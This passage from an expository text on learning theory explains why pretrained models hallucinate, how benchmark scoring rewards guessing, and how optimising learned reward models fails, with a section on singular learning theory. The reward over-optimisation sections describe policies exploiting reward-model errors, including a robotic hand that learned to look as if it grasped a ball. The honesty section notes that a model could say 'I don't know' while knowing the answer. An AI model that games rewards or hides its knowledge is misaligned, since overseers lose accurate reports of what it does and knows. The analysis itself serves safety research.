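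This is because the setting treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. If only one in a thousand is true, on average 99.9 per cent of the new statements the model produces will be false, whichever ones it produces. A larger corpus does not change this as long as the model keeps producing new statements and true statements remain rare among the unseen ones. Das and Srivastava also point out that the setting counts a statement as true only if the source of the corpus can produce it. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia lacks would count as a hallucination.

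Das and Srivastava's result applies to birthdays but not to arithmetic, because a model can say new things without this penalty when truths follow rules. In a different theoretical setting, a learner receives valid strings from an unknown language and must generate new ones. Panigrahi and Wei (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, recall that for any countable collection of possible languages, some method makes only finitely many errors. They study larger collections, in which some languages can be generated only if errors may continue forever at a limited rate.

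### Abstaining, looking things up and later training

Adding "I don't know" to the corpus does not remove the lower bound on the rate of falsehoods. People write "I don't know" when they themselves lack an answer. A calibrated model learns how often they write it, which is different from learning when its own training data lack the answer.

Later training can teach the model that difference, and the theorem does not rule this out. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models. A system with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and say "I don't know" to the rest. It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text.

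*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports an experiment with a training reward that checks answers against retrieved documents. When writing biographies, the trained model made fewer claims but almost as many correct ones. Its average score on ten tests of general ability was 62.2, compared with 61.6 before. This is evidence that later training can remove many false claims with little loss of correct claims or general ability, at least while the reward remains a good measure of truth. Retrieval during use can also supply missing facts, but it doesn't settle how the model should respond when the search finds nothing.

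### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues also claim that hallucinations persist through later training because developers choose models by their scores on tests that reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, while "I don't know" scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, used a ten-point scale on which abstaining could score lower than an answer with factual errors.

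They propose adding a confidence threshold t to each question. The instructions would tell the model that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model is right with probability c, answering has an expected score of

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when c is above t. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a mistake costs 3 points, and with 90 per cent it costs 9. Stating the penalty lets the same model guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when mistakes are costly.

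*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, adds a test of this proposal. The test used 4,326 factual questions and four leading models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. To reduce hallucination, each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method beat the unmodified model at every penalty, though with no penalty the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

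With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four unmodified models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. They were overconfident even though the instructions stated the penalty for a wrong answer.

The experiment supports the claim that scoring rules affect which system wins a test. It does not show whether developers would train more cautious models if leaderboards changed. Users also rarely state a confidence threshold, so a company would still have to decide how sure its chatbot should be before it answers a medical question.

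### False statements and dishonest ones

Kalai and Vempala distinguish factuality from honesty, and suggest that a model may be said to lie when it contradicts its training data. In their idealised setting, where the training data contain only facts, they count every falsehood as untruthful. This stretches the meaning of "untruthful", because a wrong birthday for someone the training data never mention doesn't contradict those data.

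Honesty usually means saying what one believes, and the theorem has no term for belief. The model that gives each of 365 dates the same probability represents its uncertainty accurately, yet every sentence it generates states one date as fact. Because good text prediction alone can produce false statements, they are weak evidence that a pretrained model aims to deceive. Researchers can often predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is correct, so later training may be able to make its words reflect that information.

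The theory also misses dishonesty that involves no false answer about the world. Because "I don't know" always counts as valid, a model that says this when it does know the answer has an error rate of zero. Under the proposed scoring, it would lose the point for a right answer but score the same as a model that really didn't know.

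## Reward models that are accurate on their data and fail when optimised

Much of a language model's later training uses a reward model, a network that scores each reply. People compare pairs of replies, developers fit the reward model to the comparisons, and then they train the language model to write replies that score highly. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the developers collect all the comparisons beforehand, fitting the reward model is an ordinary offline problem. Using it is harder because the replies it has to score change as the language model learns.

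Suppose the company draws pairs of replies from its chatbot and asks its staff which one is better. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each reply y to a prompt x has an unknown true reward r(x, y), and that a person prefers y to y′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y))).

If the rewards are equal, this probability is 50 per cent. A difference of 1 gives 73 per cent and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. The company then chooses the reward model r̂ that makes the staff's choices most probable. Adding the same number to every reply's reward does not change these probabilities, so comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

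If the comparisons are i.i.d., bounds like those in earlier sections limit the average error on new pairs from the same source. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give one for rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward differences is at most

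C √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of comparisons and C depends on how large the rewards can be. The average runs over the pairs in the dataset. If the two replies in every pair are equally long, for example, the reward model can be completely wrong about the value of length without adding anything to this error.

### From an error of 0.01 to an error of 0.5

A policy π gives each reply y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). Let π₀ be the reference policy, the chatbot that wrote the replies people compared, and let e be the size of the reward model's error on a reply. Under a new policy π, the average error is

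E_π[e] = E₀[(π/π₀) · e] ≤ C∞ · E₀[e],

where E₀ is the average over replies from π₀, and C∞ is the largest value of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) for any reply.

Suppose the reward model scores 99 per cent of the old chatbot's replies exactly right and gives the other 1 per cent, which are long and sound confident, one point too many. Its average error is 0.01. If training makes these long replies 50 times as likely, they become half of the chatbot's replies, and the average error rises to 0.5. Training is likely to shift the chatbot towards them because it raises the probability of replies with high scores, including overrated ones.

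A related inequality uses the average ratio instead of the largest one:

E_π[e] ≤ √(C(π) · E₀[e²]), with C(π) = E_π[π/π₀].

The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the example, half of the new replies have a ratio of 50 and the other half have a ratio of about 0.5, so C(π) is about 25. The mean squared error under π₀ is 0.01, so the bound is 0.50, almost exactly the true value.

Both inequalities fail if the new policy writes replies that the old one never would, because the ratio is then infinite. Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound for classifiers that still applies in this case, in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). Let L(h) be the error rate of a classifier h on the data distribution D, and L′(h) its error rate on a new distribution D′. Then every h in the class H satisfies

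L′(h) ≤ L(h) + Δ + min (L(g) + L′(g)), the minimum running over all g in H.

Δ is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees under D and how often it disagrees under D′. To prove the bound, let g be the classifier that attains the minimum. Under D′, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of g plus the rate at which h and g disagree. That disagreement rate is at most Δ higher than their disagreement rate under D. The rate under D is in turn at most L(h) + L(g). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

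The company can estimate L(h) with a test set and, at least in principle, Δ with unlabelled inputs from both distributions. But the minimum contains L′(g), which nobody can measure without labels from the new distribution, which the company lacks. Users of the bound generally have to assume that some classifier in H does well on both distributions. Reward models present a further difficulty because D′ consists of replies from a policy that does not exist until training is over.

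Δ can also be large. In the example where all the company's replies lay along a diagonal, two lines could agree on every reply and disagree almost everywhere else, so Δ could be close to 1. For a class of networks that can fit arbitrary labels, Δ is about as large as the biggest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any set of inputs, which is 0.49 in the example with long replies.

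### When low error still leads to a bad policy

A policy's regret is the amount by which its true expected reward falls short of the best policy's. A reward model can have low expected error on the data distribution, yet optimising it can produce a policy with high regret. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) called this an error–regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They proved that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error there are realistic data distributions that allow a mismatch.

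Both results are easy to see for a single prompt. If the data distribution gives every reply a probability of at least p, an average error of ε means that no reply has an error above ε/p. The reply with the highest score then has a true reward at most 2ε/p below that of the best reply. For text, p is very small because there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. At least one of them has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less, so the guarantee would require an average error below that.

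Fix ε and suppose that true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Take a harmful reply with a true reward of 0 and a probability below ε/2 under the data distribution. A reward model can score every other reply correctly and give this one a score of 2. Its average error is below ε, but the policy that maximises the score always gives the harmful reply.

The usual remedy is to penalise the chatbot for moving away from the reference policy. Developers maximise

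E_π[r̂] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective gives each reply a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(r̂(x, y)/β).

Fluri and colleagues found that similar problems persist with this kind of regularisation. Suppose β is 0.1 and the harmful reply has a probability of one in a million under π₀. If the reward model scores that reply 2.6 and every other reply correctly, its average error is 0.0000026. Yet the regularised policy produces the harmful reply about 90 per cent of the time, even if all other replies have the maximum reward of 1. This happens because the score needed to overcome the penalty grows only logarithmically as the reply becomes rarer, while the reply's contribution to the average error shrinks in proportion to its probability.

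Capping scores at 1 would help here, because no reply could then become more than e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times likelier. That limits the harmful reply's probability to about 2 per cent, but there may be many such replies.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine how the outcome depends on the distribution of the reward model's errors. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a reply and X is the error. Suppose X and V are independent and light-tailed (very large values are at least exponentially rare), and V has no upper limit. Then, as developers weaken the KL penalty, the true value of the best policy's replies grows without limit.

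If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to π₀. Suppose the chance that π₀ writes a reply scoring above t is 1/t², so a score above a million has probability 10⁻¹². A policy that writes such replies one time in 100,000, and otherwise behaves like π₀, has an average score at least 10 higher. Its KL divergence from π₀ is less than 0.00016 nats. If the high scores come from errors, the true value of its replies has hardly changed.

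Kwa and colleagues also measured the scores of two open reward models. On replies sampled from a chatbot, the scores looked light-tailed. A search for inputs with extreme scores found only modest scores, on very improbable inputs. Using the best of these inputs 1 per cent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This suggests that errors in current reward models may also be light-tailed. But Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of true value, so they doubt that the KL penalty alone explains why RLHF has worked so far.

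### Acting on the lowest plausible reward

Coverage is how well a fixed dataset represents the replies a policy would write. Zhu and colleagues proved that good coverage of the best policy is not enough if developers choose replies by fitted reward alone. In one problem with four possible replies, choosing the one with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for any number of comparisons above one.

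Fitted rewards are least reliable for replies with few comparisons. Suppose a reply appears in a single comparison and happens to win. Fitting then sets its reward as high as the model permits. A thousand more comparisons between other replies do not correct this, and a policy optimised for the highest reward will produce that reply.

The remedy is pessimism, which means judging each policy by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm does this in three steps.

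1. Fit the feature weights to the comparisons as before.
2. Collect all weights close enough to the fitted ones that the error bound does not rule them out.
3. For each policy, compute the lowest expected reward that any of these weights give it, and choose the policy for which this is highest.

For example, if one reply has an estimated reward of 0.8 ± 0.02 from thousands of comparisons and another has 1.0 ± 0.5 from four, the algorithm prefers the first because its lower bound is higher (0.78 versus 0.5).

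To see why this works, let J(π) be the true expected reward of a policy and J₋(π) its pessimistic estimate, both measured relative to the same reference reply. With high probability the true weights are among those considered in the second step, so J₋ is never above J. If π̂ is the chosen policy and π* the best one, then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − J₋(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − J₋(π*).

The last step holds because π̂ has the highest pessimistic estimate. The right-hand side is just the uncertainty about π*, so it does not matter how badly the data cover all the other policies. In full, the loss is at most

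C √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n) · ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ* − v)‖.

Here φ* is the average feature vector of the best policy's replies, v is the feature vector of a reference reply, and Σ measures how much the compared pairs differed in each feature. The last factor is large when the best policy depends on features that rarely varied in the data. Zhu and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

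The theorem applies only to linear rewards, and nobody can run the algorithm as written on a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the penalties already used in RLHF, which keep the chatbot close to its original policy, serve the same purpose.

### A stronger penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation. They conclude that over-optimisation happens partly because the usual algorithms waste information in the comparisons, and not solely because the comparisons contain too little of it.

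One proposal is to penalise the chi-squared divergence, which is (C(π) − 1)/2. Because C(π) limits how much the reward model's error can grow, the penalty is high where the reward model could be badly wrong. The KL divergence can stay small even when C(π) is large. If a policy raises one reply's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, its KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but C(π) is about 101.

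Their algorithm is a small change to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. For each comparison, let z₊ be the ratio π/π₀ for the preferred reply and z₋ the ratio for the other one. DPO maximises the sum of

ln σ(β ln z₊ − β ln z₋), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

Huang and colleagues replace ln z by z + ln z and limit how large the difference can get. With a suitable β, the resulting policy π̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

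J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ V e^(2R) √(C(π*) ln(|Π|/δ) / n),

where R is the largest possible reward, V limits the reward differences that the policies imply, and |Π| is the number of policies the network can represent. As with Zhu and colleagues' result, only the coverage of π* matters. DPO's guarantee needs the data to cover every policy it might choose.

The theorem assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the best regularised policy. The ideal β depends on C(π*), which the company does not know. For a network with a million 32-bit weights, ln|Π| is about 22 million. Even if we ignore the factor V e^(2R), with a C(π*) of 25 it would take over 500 million comparisons to bring the bound below 1. So the theorem is better evidence for the choice of penalty than for the safety of any particular chatbot.

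### Picking the best of N replies

Over-optimisation can occur without training the chatbot. In best-of-N sampling, the company draws N replies from π₀ and shows the user the one with the highest score. This makes each reply at most N times as likely as it is under π₀, so the reward model's average error on the chosen replies is at most √(N · ε²), where ε² is its mean squared error under π₀. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 for N = 100 and 1 for N = 10,000.

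Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the total loss compared with a policy π*. Up to constants it is at most

R · C(π*) ln(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²).

As N grows, the first term falls because the samples are more likely to include a good reply, and the second rises because they are also more likely to include an overrated one. They prove that this rise is real in some cases, and that even with the best N the loss can be of order ε^(2/3).

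For any algorithm, some combination of true rewards and reward model gives a loss of at least ¼ √(C · ε²), where C ≥ 16 is the allowed limit on C(π*). The reward model can be wrong about replies that π* favours but π₀ rarely writes, and these errors add little to ε. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes coverage as the central premise of such methods, which work only if the original model already gives good replies a non-negligible probability.

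Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, comes within a constant factor of this limit. It aims to output each reply with probability

π₀(y|x) · max((r̂(x, y) − τ)/β, 0),

which is the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. The algorithm first draws N replies and uses their scores to find the threshold τ at which the probabilities sum to one. It then draws new replies and accepts each with a chance proportional to (r̂ − τ)/β, rejecting any that score below τ. It outputs the first reply it accepts.

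Suppose nearly all replies score 0.5, one in a million is wrongly scored 1, and β is 0.1. Then τ is about 0.4, and the overrated reply becomes 6 times as likely. A KL penalty of the same strength would make it 148 times as likely. Best-of-N with a million samples would output it 63 per cent of the time.

On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew. The new method's accuracy did not fall in this way. Its guarantee holds for any large enough N, but the company still has to choose β without knowing ε or C(π*).

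### Measured over-optimisation, from 2022 to 2026

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this failure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, which labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons and optimised a chatbot against each reward model, while tracking the gold model's scores for the replies.

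The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the curves were

d(a − b·d) for best-of-N, and d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the reward model. They chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. According to this formula, the score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back where it started at twice that distance.

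Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original policy, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

The problem also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar trends for DPO and two related methods, with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

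Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K)).

The argument treats the true rewards of different replies as independent Gaussian draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and the data give no information about any others. A policy can at best pick the top reply among those 2M, and the expected maximum of 2M Gaussian draws grows only as √(2 ln(2M)). The KL limit gives the other half of the formula. Developers should therefore let K grow in proportion to ln M, because a larger K risks over-optimisation and a smaller one wastes data.

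They tested the effect of the number of comparisons, M, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain for the smallest model followed √(ln M) with an R² of 0.992. A plain ln M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, while √M reached only 0.803. These results are clear evidence that returns diminish fast, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. In the theory, this 500-fold increase in M raises the limit on the gain by less than 40 per cent.

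The assumption of independent rewards is strong because real reward models learn from similar replies. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold model to find each peak, which a company could imitate only by asking people to judge new replies. They have not yet tested the formula with human labels or by actually training the policy.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

Developers can address much of the problem described above by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, so that the data don't only describe an old policy. Suppose each round of training makes no reply more than twice as likely, and new comparisons then bring the average error back to 0.01. The average error never exceeds 0.02, and six rounds are enough to make a reply 50 times more likely. Developers can also choose which comparisons to collect. Zhu and colleagues point out that their error bound identifies the pairs whose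 differences the existing data cover worst.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, the total gain is

d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k).

The peak is then k times further away and k times as high, but the gold score still falls beyond it. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, so that the tenth round brings as much improvement as the first. Gao and colleagues say this assumption can hold only up to some number of rounds. Huang and colleagues also consider fresh feedback impractical in many settings.

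New comparisons also come from replies the current policy usually writes, so they will probably miss very rare ones. UK AISI asks whether similar methods could work on candidate actions before the system takes any of them. A system could also abstain when it is unsure, but its overseers may then learn nothing about the hardest cases.

As with the filter's labels, more data from the same judges does not correct errors they make every time. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The experiments with gold models cannot show this kind of failure, because the gold model's score is correct by definition.

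## How singular learning theory measures the complexity of a solution

A PAC-Bayes bound improves when a large region of weight settings fits the data equally well. Singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning, gives the size of such regions. It measures a solution's complexity by a number λ, the learning coefficient, which replaces d/2 in the formulas of classical statistics, where d is the number of parameters.

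A model p(x|w) gives an example x a probability that depends on d parameters, w = (w₁, …, w_d). Its loss L(w) is the expected value of −ln p(x|w) when x comes from the true distribution q. If w₀ has the lowest possible loss, the excess loss of any other w is

K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀).

When the model can reproduce q exactly, K(w) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the model with parameters w.

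A few very small models show how the theory works. Suppose the company wants to predict the severity of a reply from a score x. Each model predicts the severity as cx plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the models differ only in how the coefficient c depends on their parameters. Suppose also that the score is useless, so the true c is zero, and that x² averages 2. The excess loss is then K = c².

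### Different weights, same predictions

If c = w, then K = w², so the best parameter is w = 0 and K curves upwards around it. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, calls a model regular for q if a single setting of the parameters is best and K curves upwards in every direction around it, and singular otherwise. When the model can reproduce q, the curvature of K at the best setting equals the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how fast the model's predictions change with each parameter.

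If c = ab, the model is a tiny neural network that multiplies x by an input weight b and then by an output weight a. Every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is perfect, so the best settings form a cross made of the two axes. The Fisher information is the matrix with rows (2b², 2ab) and (2ab, 2a²). Its determinant is zero everywhere, so at any point some small change to the weights has no first-order effect on the predictions. At the origin, every entry of the matrix is zero.

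Larger networks are singular for similar reasons. Doubling the incoming weights of a ReLU unit and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. If all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any values. If two units have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet calls the ReLU rescaling "boring" because it is available everywhere. If it were the only redundancy, we could treat all rescaled copies of a network as one network and go back to ordinary statistics. He is more interested in redundancies that differ between regions of parameters, because they reflect different ways of modelling the data. The cross shows such a difference. At the origin, either weight can move freely, but not both at once. Elsewhere on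 an axis, only one of the two can.

Watanabe sees a problem for alignment in singular models. Their individual weights have no fixed role, so people can't read a network's weights to check whether it learned what its designer intended. Merging all weight settings that give the same function into one point does not solve this, because the resulting space generally has infinitely many dimensions near a singularity.

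### The volume of nearly optimal parameters

Let V(ε) be the prior probability of all parameters with an excess loss of at most ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ C · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m−1),

where C is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number between 1 and d. If λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so nearly optimal parameters remain plentiful even when the standard is strict.

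Suppose the prior is uniform between −1 and 1 for every parameter. If c = w, then K ≤ ε means |w| ≤ √ε, so V(ε) = √ε and λ = 1/2. If c = w², then K = w⁴, V(ε) is the fourth root of ε and λ = 1/4. For ε = 10⁻⁸, one setting in 10,000 is good enough when c = w, and one in 100 when c = w².

Now let c = u + v. A filter that scores hostile wording and technical detail has this form if the two scores always rise together, because its predictions then depend only on the sum of the two weights. The good settings form a strip along the line u + v = 0, so V(ε) is about √ε and λ is 1/2, even though the model has two parameters. If the data determined u and v separately, as with K = u² + v², the good settings would form a disc of radius √ε and λ would be 1.

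For the tiny network, K = a²b², so a setting is good enough if |ab| ≤ s, where s = √ε. If |a| is at most s, any b will do, and this has probability s. If |a| has a larger value t, then |b| must be at most s/t. Integrating s/t from t = s to t = 1 gives s ln(1/s), so in total

V(ε) = √ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

The exponent is 1/2 again, but the logarithm gives a multiplicity of 2. For ε = 10⁻⁸, the good settings have about ten times the volume they have when c = w.

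| Excess loss K | Half the number of parameters | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| u² + v² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| a²b² | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |

*Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) gives two rules for combining such results. If K is a sum of two terms with separate parameters, their learning coefficients add up, and the multiplicity is m₁ + m₂ − 1. A sum of eight squares in a model with ten parameters therefore has λ = 4, which is half the number of directions in which K changes. That relation doesn't always hold, since w⁴ changes in one direction but has λ = 1/4. If K is instead the product of the two terms, the smaller λ applies, and if the two are equal, their multiplicities add up.

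### Poles and a blow-up

For most models nobody can calculate the volume directly. Watanabe's method uses the zeta function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw,

where φ is the prior density. For K = w² the integral is 1/(2z + 1). This formula makes sense for every z except −1/2, where it becomes infinite, and such a point is a pole. For K = w⁴ the result is 1/(4z + 1), with a pole at −1/4. For K = a²b² the integral splits into two equal factors and gives 1/(2z + 1)², so the pole at −1/2 has order 2.

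In general, the largest pole is at −λ and its order is m. To see the connection, suppose V(t) = t^λ for t between 0 and 1. The density of parameters with excess loss t is then λt^(λ−1), and

ζ(z) = ∫ t^z · λt^(λ−1) dt = λ/(z + λ),

which has its pole at −λ.

The calculation is just as easy whenever K is a product of even powers, with a factor uⱼ^(2kⱼ) for each coordinate. If the volume element contains factors |uⱼ|^(hⱼ), the integral has a pole at −(hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) for each coordinate with kⱼ above zero. Therefore

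λ = min (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ),

and m is the number of coordinates that attain the minimum.

A theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 reduces the general case to this one. For any analytic K (one that equals a power series near every point), a change of coordinates turns K into a product of powers. The new coordinates usually come in several patches, and λ is the lowest value found in any patch.

The basic step is a blow-up, and K = u² + v² needs only one. Put u = r and v = rs, so that s is the slope of the line from the origin to the point (u, v). Then

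K = r²(1 + s²), and du dv = |r| dr ds.

In the patch where s is between −1 and 1, the factor 1 + s² is between 1 and 2, so it does not affect the exponent. This leaves r² with k = 1 and h = 1, which gives λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, the same as for the disc. A second patch with u and v exchanged covers the steeper lines and gives the same value.

Harder cases need many blow-ups. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algebraic method for computing λ for models with two parameters. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) restates the known results that the poles are always rational and that an analytic change of coordinates does not alter them. Rescaling a network's weights without changing its function therefore leaves λ unchanged, although it can change the norm of the weights, which many generalisation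 bounds use.

### From volume to free energy

The free energy is minus the logarithm of the probability that a Bayesian model gives to the whole dataset,

F = −ln ∫ p(x₁|w) ⋯ p(xₙ|w) φ(w) dw.

Compared with the best setting, parameters with excess loss K(w) typically give the n examples a probability lower by a factor of about exp(−nK(w)). This factor is close to 1 when K(w) is well below 1/n and negligible when K(w) is much larger. The integral is therefore roughly the probability under the best setting times V(1/n). Taking logarithms gives Watanabe's formula,

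F = nL + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded random term,

where L is the average loss of the best setting on the sample.

This argument replaces the excess loss on the sample with its expected value K. Watanabe's proof uses Hironaka's coordinates to show that the random difference between the two adds only the last term. The theorem assumes i.i.d. examples, a closed and bounded set of parameters, an analytic K, and a smooth prior that is positive at the best settings. It also requires that, near those settings, the variance of the log-probability ratio is at most a constant times K. If this condition fails, the free energy can grow differently. Networks with ReLU units need separate arguments, because a ReLU has a corner and so is not analytic.

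We can also read the free energy as a code length, the number of nats needed to transmit the data using the model. If the receiver knew the best parameters, nL nats would be enough. Not knowing them adds λ ln n nats. With a million examples, each unit of λ adds 13.8 nats, or about 20 bits.

In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, and Watanabe's formula agrees up to a bounded term with the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have used since 1978 to choose between models. The criterion adds a penalty of (d/2) ln n to the loss of the best-fitting parameters. For the tiny network and a million examples, this penalty is 13.8 nats, while the corresponding terms of Watanabe's formula total 6.9 − 2.6 = 4.3 nats.

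If the prior is positive at the best settings, λ is never above d/2. Watanabe points out that Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice for avoiding subjective beliefs, is an exception. It is zero at singularities, and it makes λ at least d/2 in singular models. The learning coefficient therefore depends on the model, the prior and the true distribution.

### The error of a Bayesian prediction

To predict the next example, a Bayesian learner averages p(x|w) over the posterior. The result equals the probability the model gives to all n + 1 examples divided by the probability it gives to the first n. The expected loss of the prediction is therefore the expected increase in free energy from n to n + 1 examples, which is approximately

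L + λ(ln(n + 1) − ln n) ≈ L + λ/n.

If the model can reproduce q, the expected divergence between q and the prediction is λ/n, plus terms that shrink faster. A regular model with 1,000 parameters and 10,000 examples has an expected divergence of about 0.05 nats per example. A singular model of the same size with λ = 50 has an expected divergence of about 0.005 nats.

The true loss exceeds the best possible loss by λ/n. The generalisation gap, which is the true loss minus the training loss, is 2ν/n, where ν is the singular fluctuation. ν measures how much the log-probabilities of the training examples vary between parameters drawn from the posterior, so statisticians can estimate the gap from that variation without knowing λ or q. In a regular model that can reproduce q, both λ and ν are d/2, but in singular models they may differ.

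### How more data can change the preferred solution

Suppose the company's filter is a network with two kinds of solution. Parameters in one region judge replies only by hostile wording, and parameters in the other also take technical detail into account. The more complex solution has a λ higher by 5, and its loss is lower by 0.01 nats per reply. Each region has its own free energy, nL + λ ln n, and its posterior probability is proportional to exp(−F). The free energy of the simple region minus that of the accurate one is about

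0.01n − 5 ln n.

With 1,000 replies, the difference is −24.5, and the posterior favours the simple region by about 45 billion to one. The difference reaches zero at about 4,170 replies, where the two regions are equally probable. With 5,000 replies it is 7.4, and the accurate region is about 1,700 times as probable as the simple one. Near the point of equal probability, about 520 more replies shift the odds from ten to one for the simple region to ten to one against it.

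Such a change is a Bayesian phase transition. In a regular model the posterior narrows around one setting as data accumulate, but in a singular model it can jump between settings that work differently. Watanabe warns that these jumps make it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong.

The posterior also doesn't always favour the solution that predicts best. Within each region, the expected loss of the Bayesian prediction is about L + λ/n, so the accurate solution predicts better once 5/n is below 0.01, which happens beyond 500 replies. Between 500 and 4,170 replies, the posterior still concentrates on the region with the worse predictions, because the free energy adds up the losses on all examples, including the early ones on which the complex solution did badly.

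The figure of 4,170 is approximate. Murfet told AXRP that the unknown lower-order terms could in principle prevent such transitions even in toy systems. In this example, an additional difference of 5 nats would move the crossing by more than 500 replies. The difference in total loss over 4,170 replies also varies by chance, typically by about 9 nats from one sample to another if the accurate region contains the true distribution. The calculation describes what happens as the dataset grows, and researchers need further evidence to apply it to the steps of SGD on a fixed dataset.

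### Coefficients that mathematicians have worked out

Among solutions that fit perfectly, the posterior increasingly favours those with the smallest λ as the number of training examples n grows. If two solutions' values of λ differ by 5, the odds favouring the one with the smaller λ grow in proportion to n⁵. Mathematicians know the exact values of λ for some networks.

The best-known case is reduced-rank regression, a linear network with N inputs, H hidden units and M outputs. It multiplies the input by an H × N matrix and the result by an M × H matrix. Suppose the true relationship is a matrix of rank R, meaning that R hidden units would be enough to represent it. In 2005 Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe proved that

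λ = ½ min [(M + N)R − R² + s(M − R) + (N − R − s)(H − R − s)],

where the minimum runs over whole numbers s from 0 to min(N, H) − R. The first two terms, (M + N)R − R², are the number of independent quantities needed to specify a matrix of rank R.

For a network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and 100 outputs, half the number of weights is 10,000. The learning coefficient is much lower and depends on the true rank.

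| True rank | λ with a hidden layer | λ without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,750 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 3,987.5 | 5,000 |
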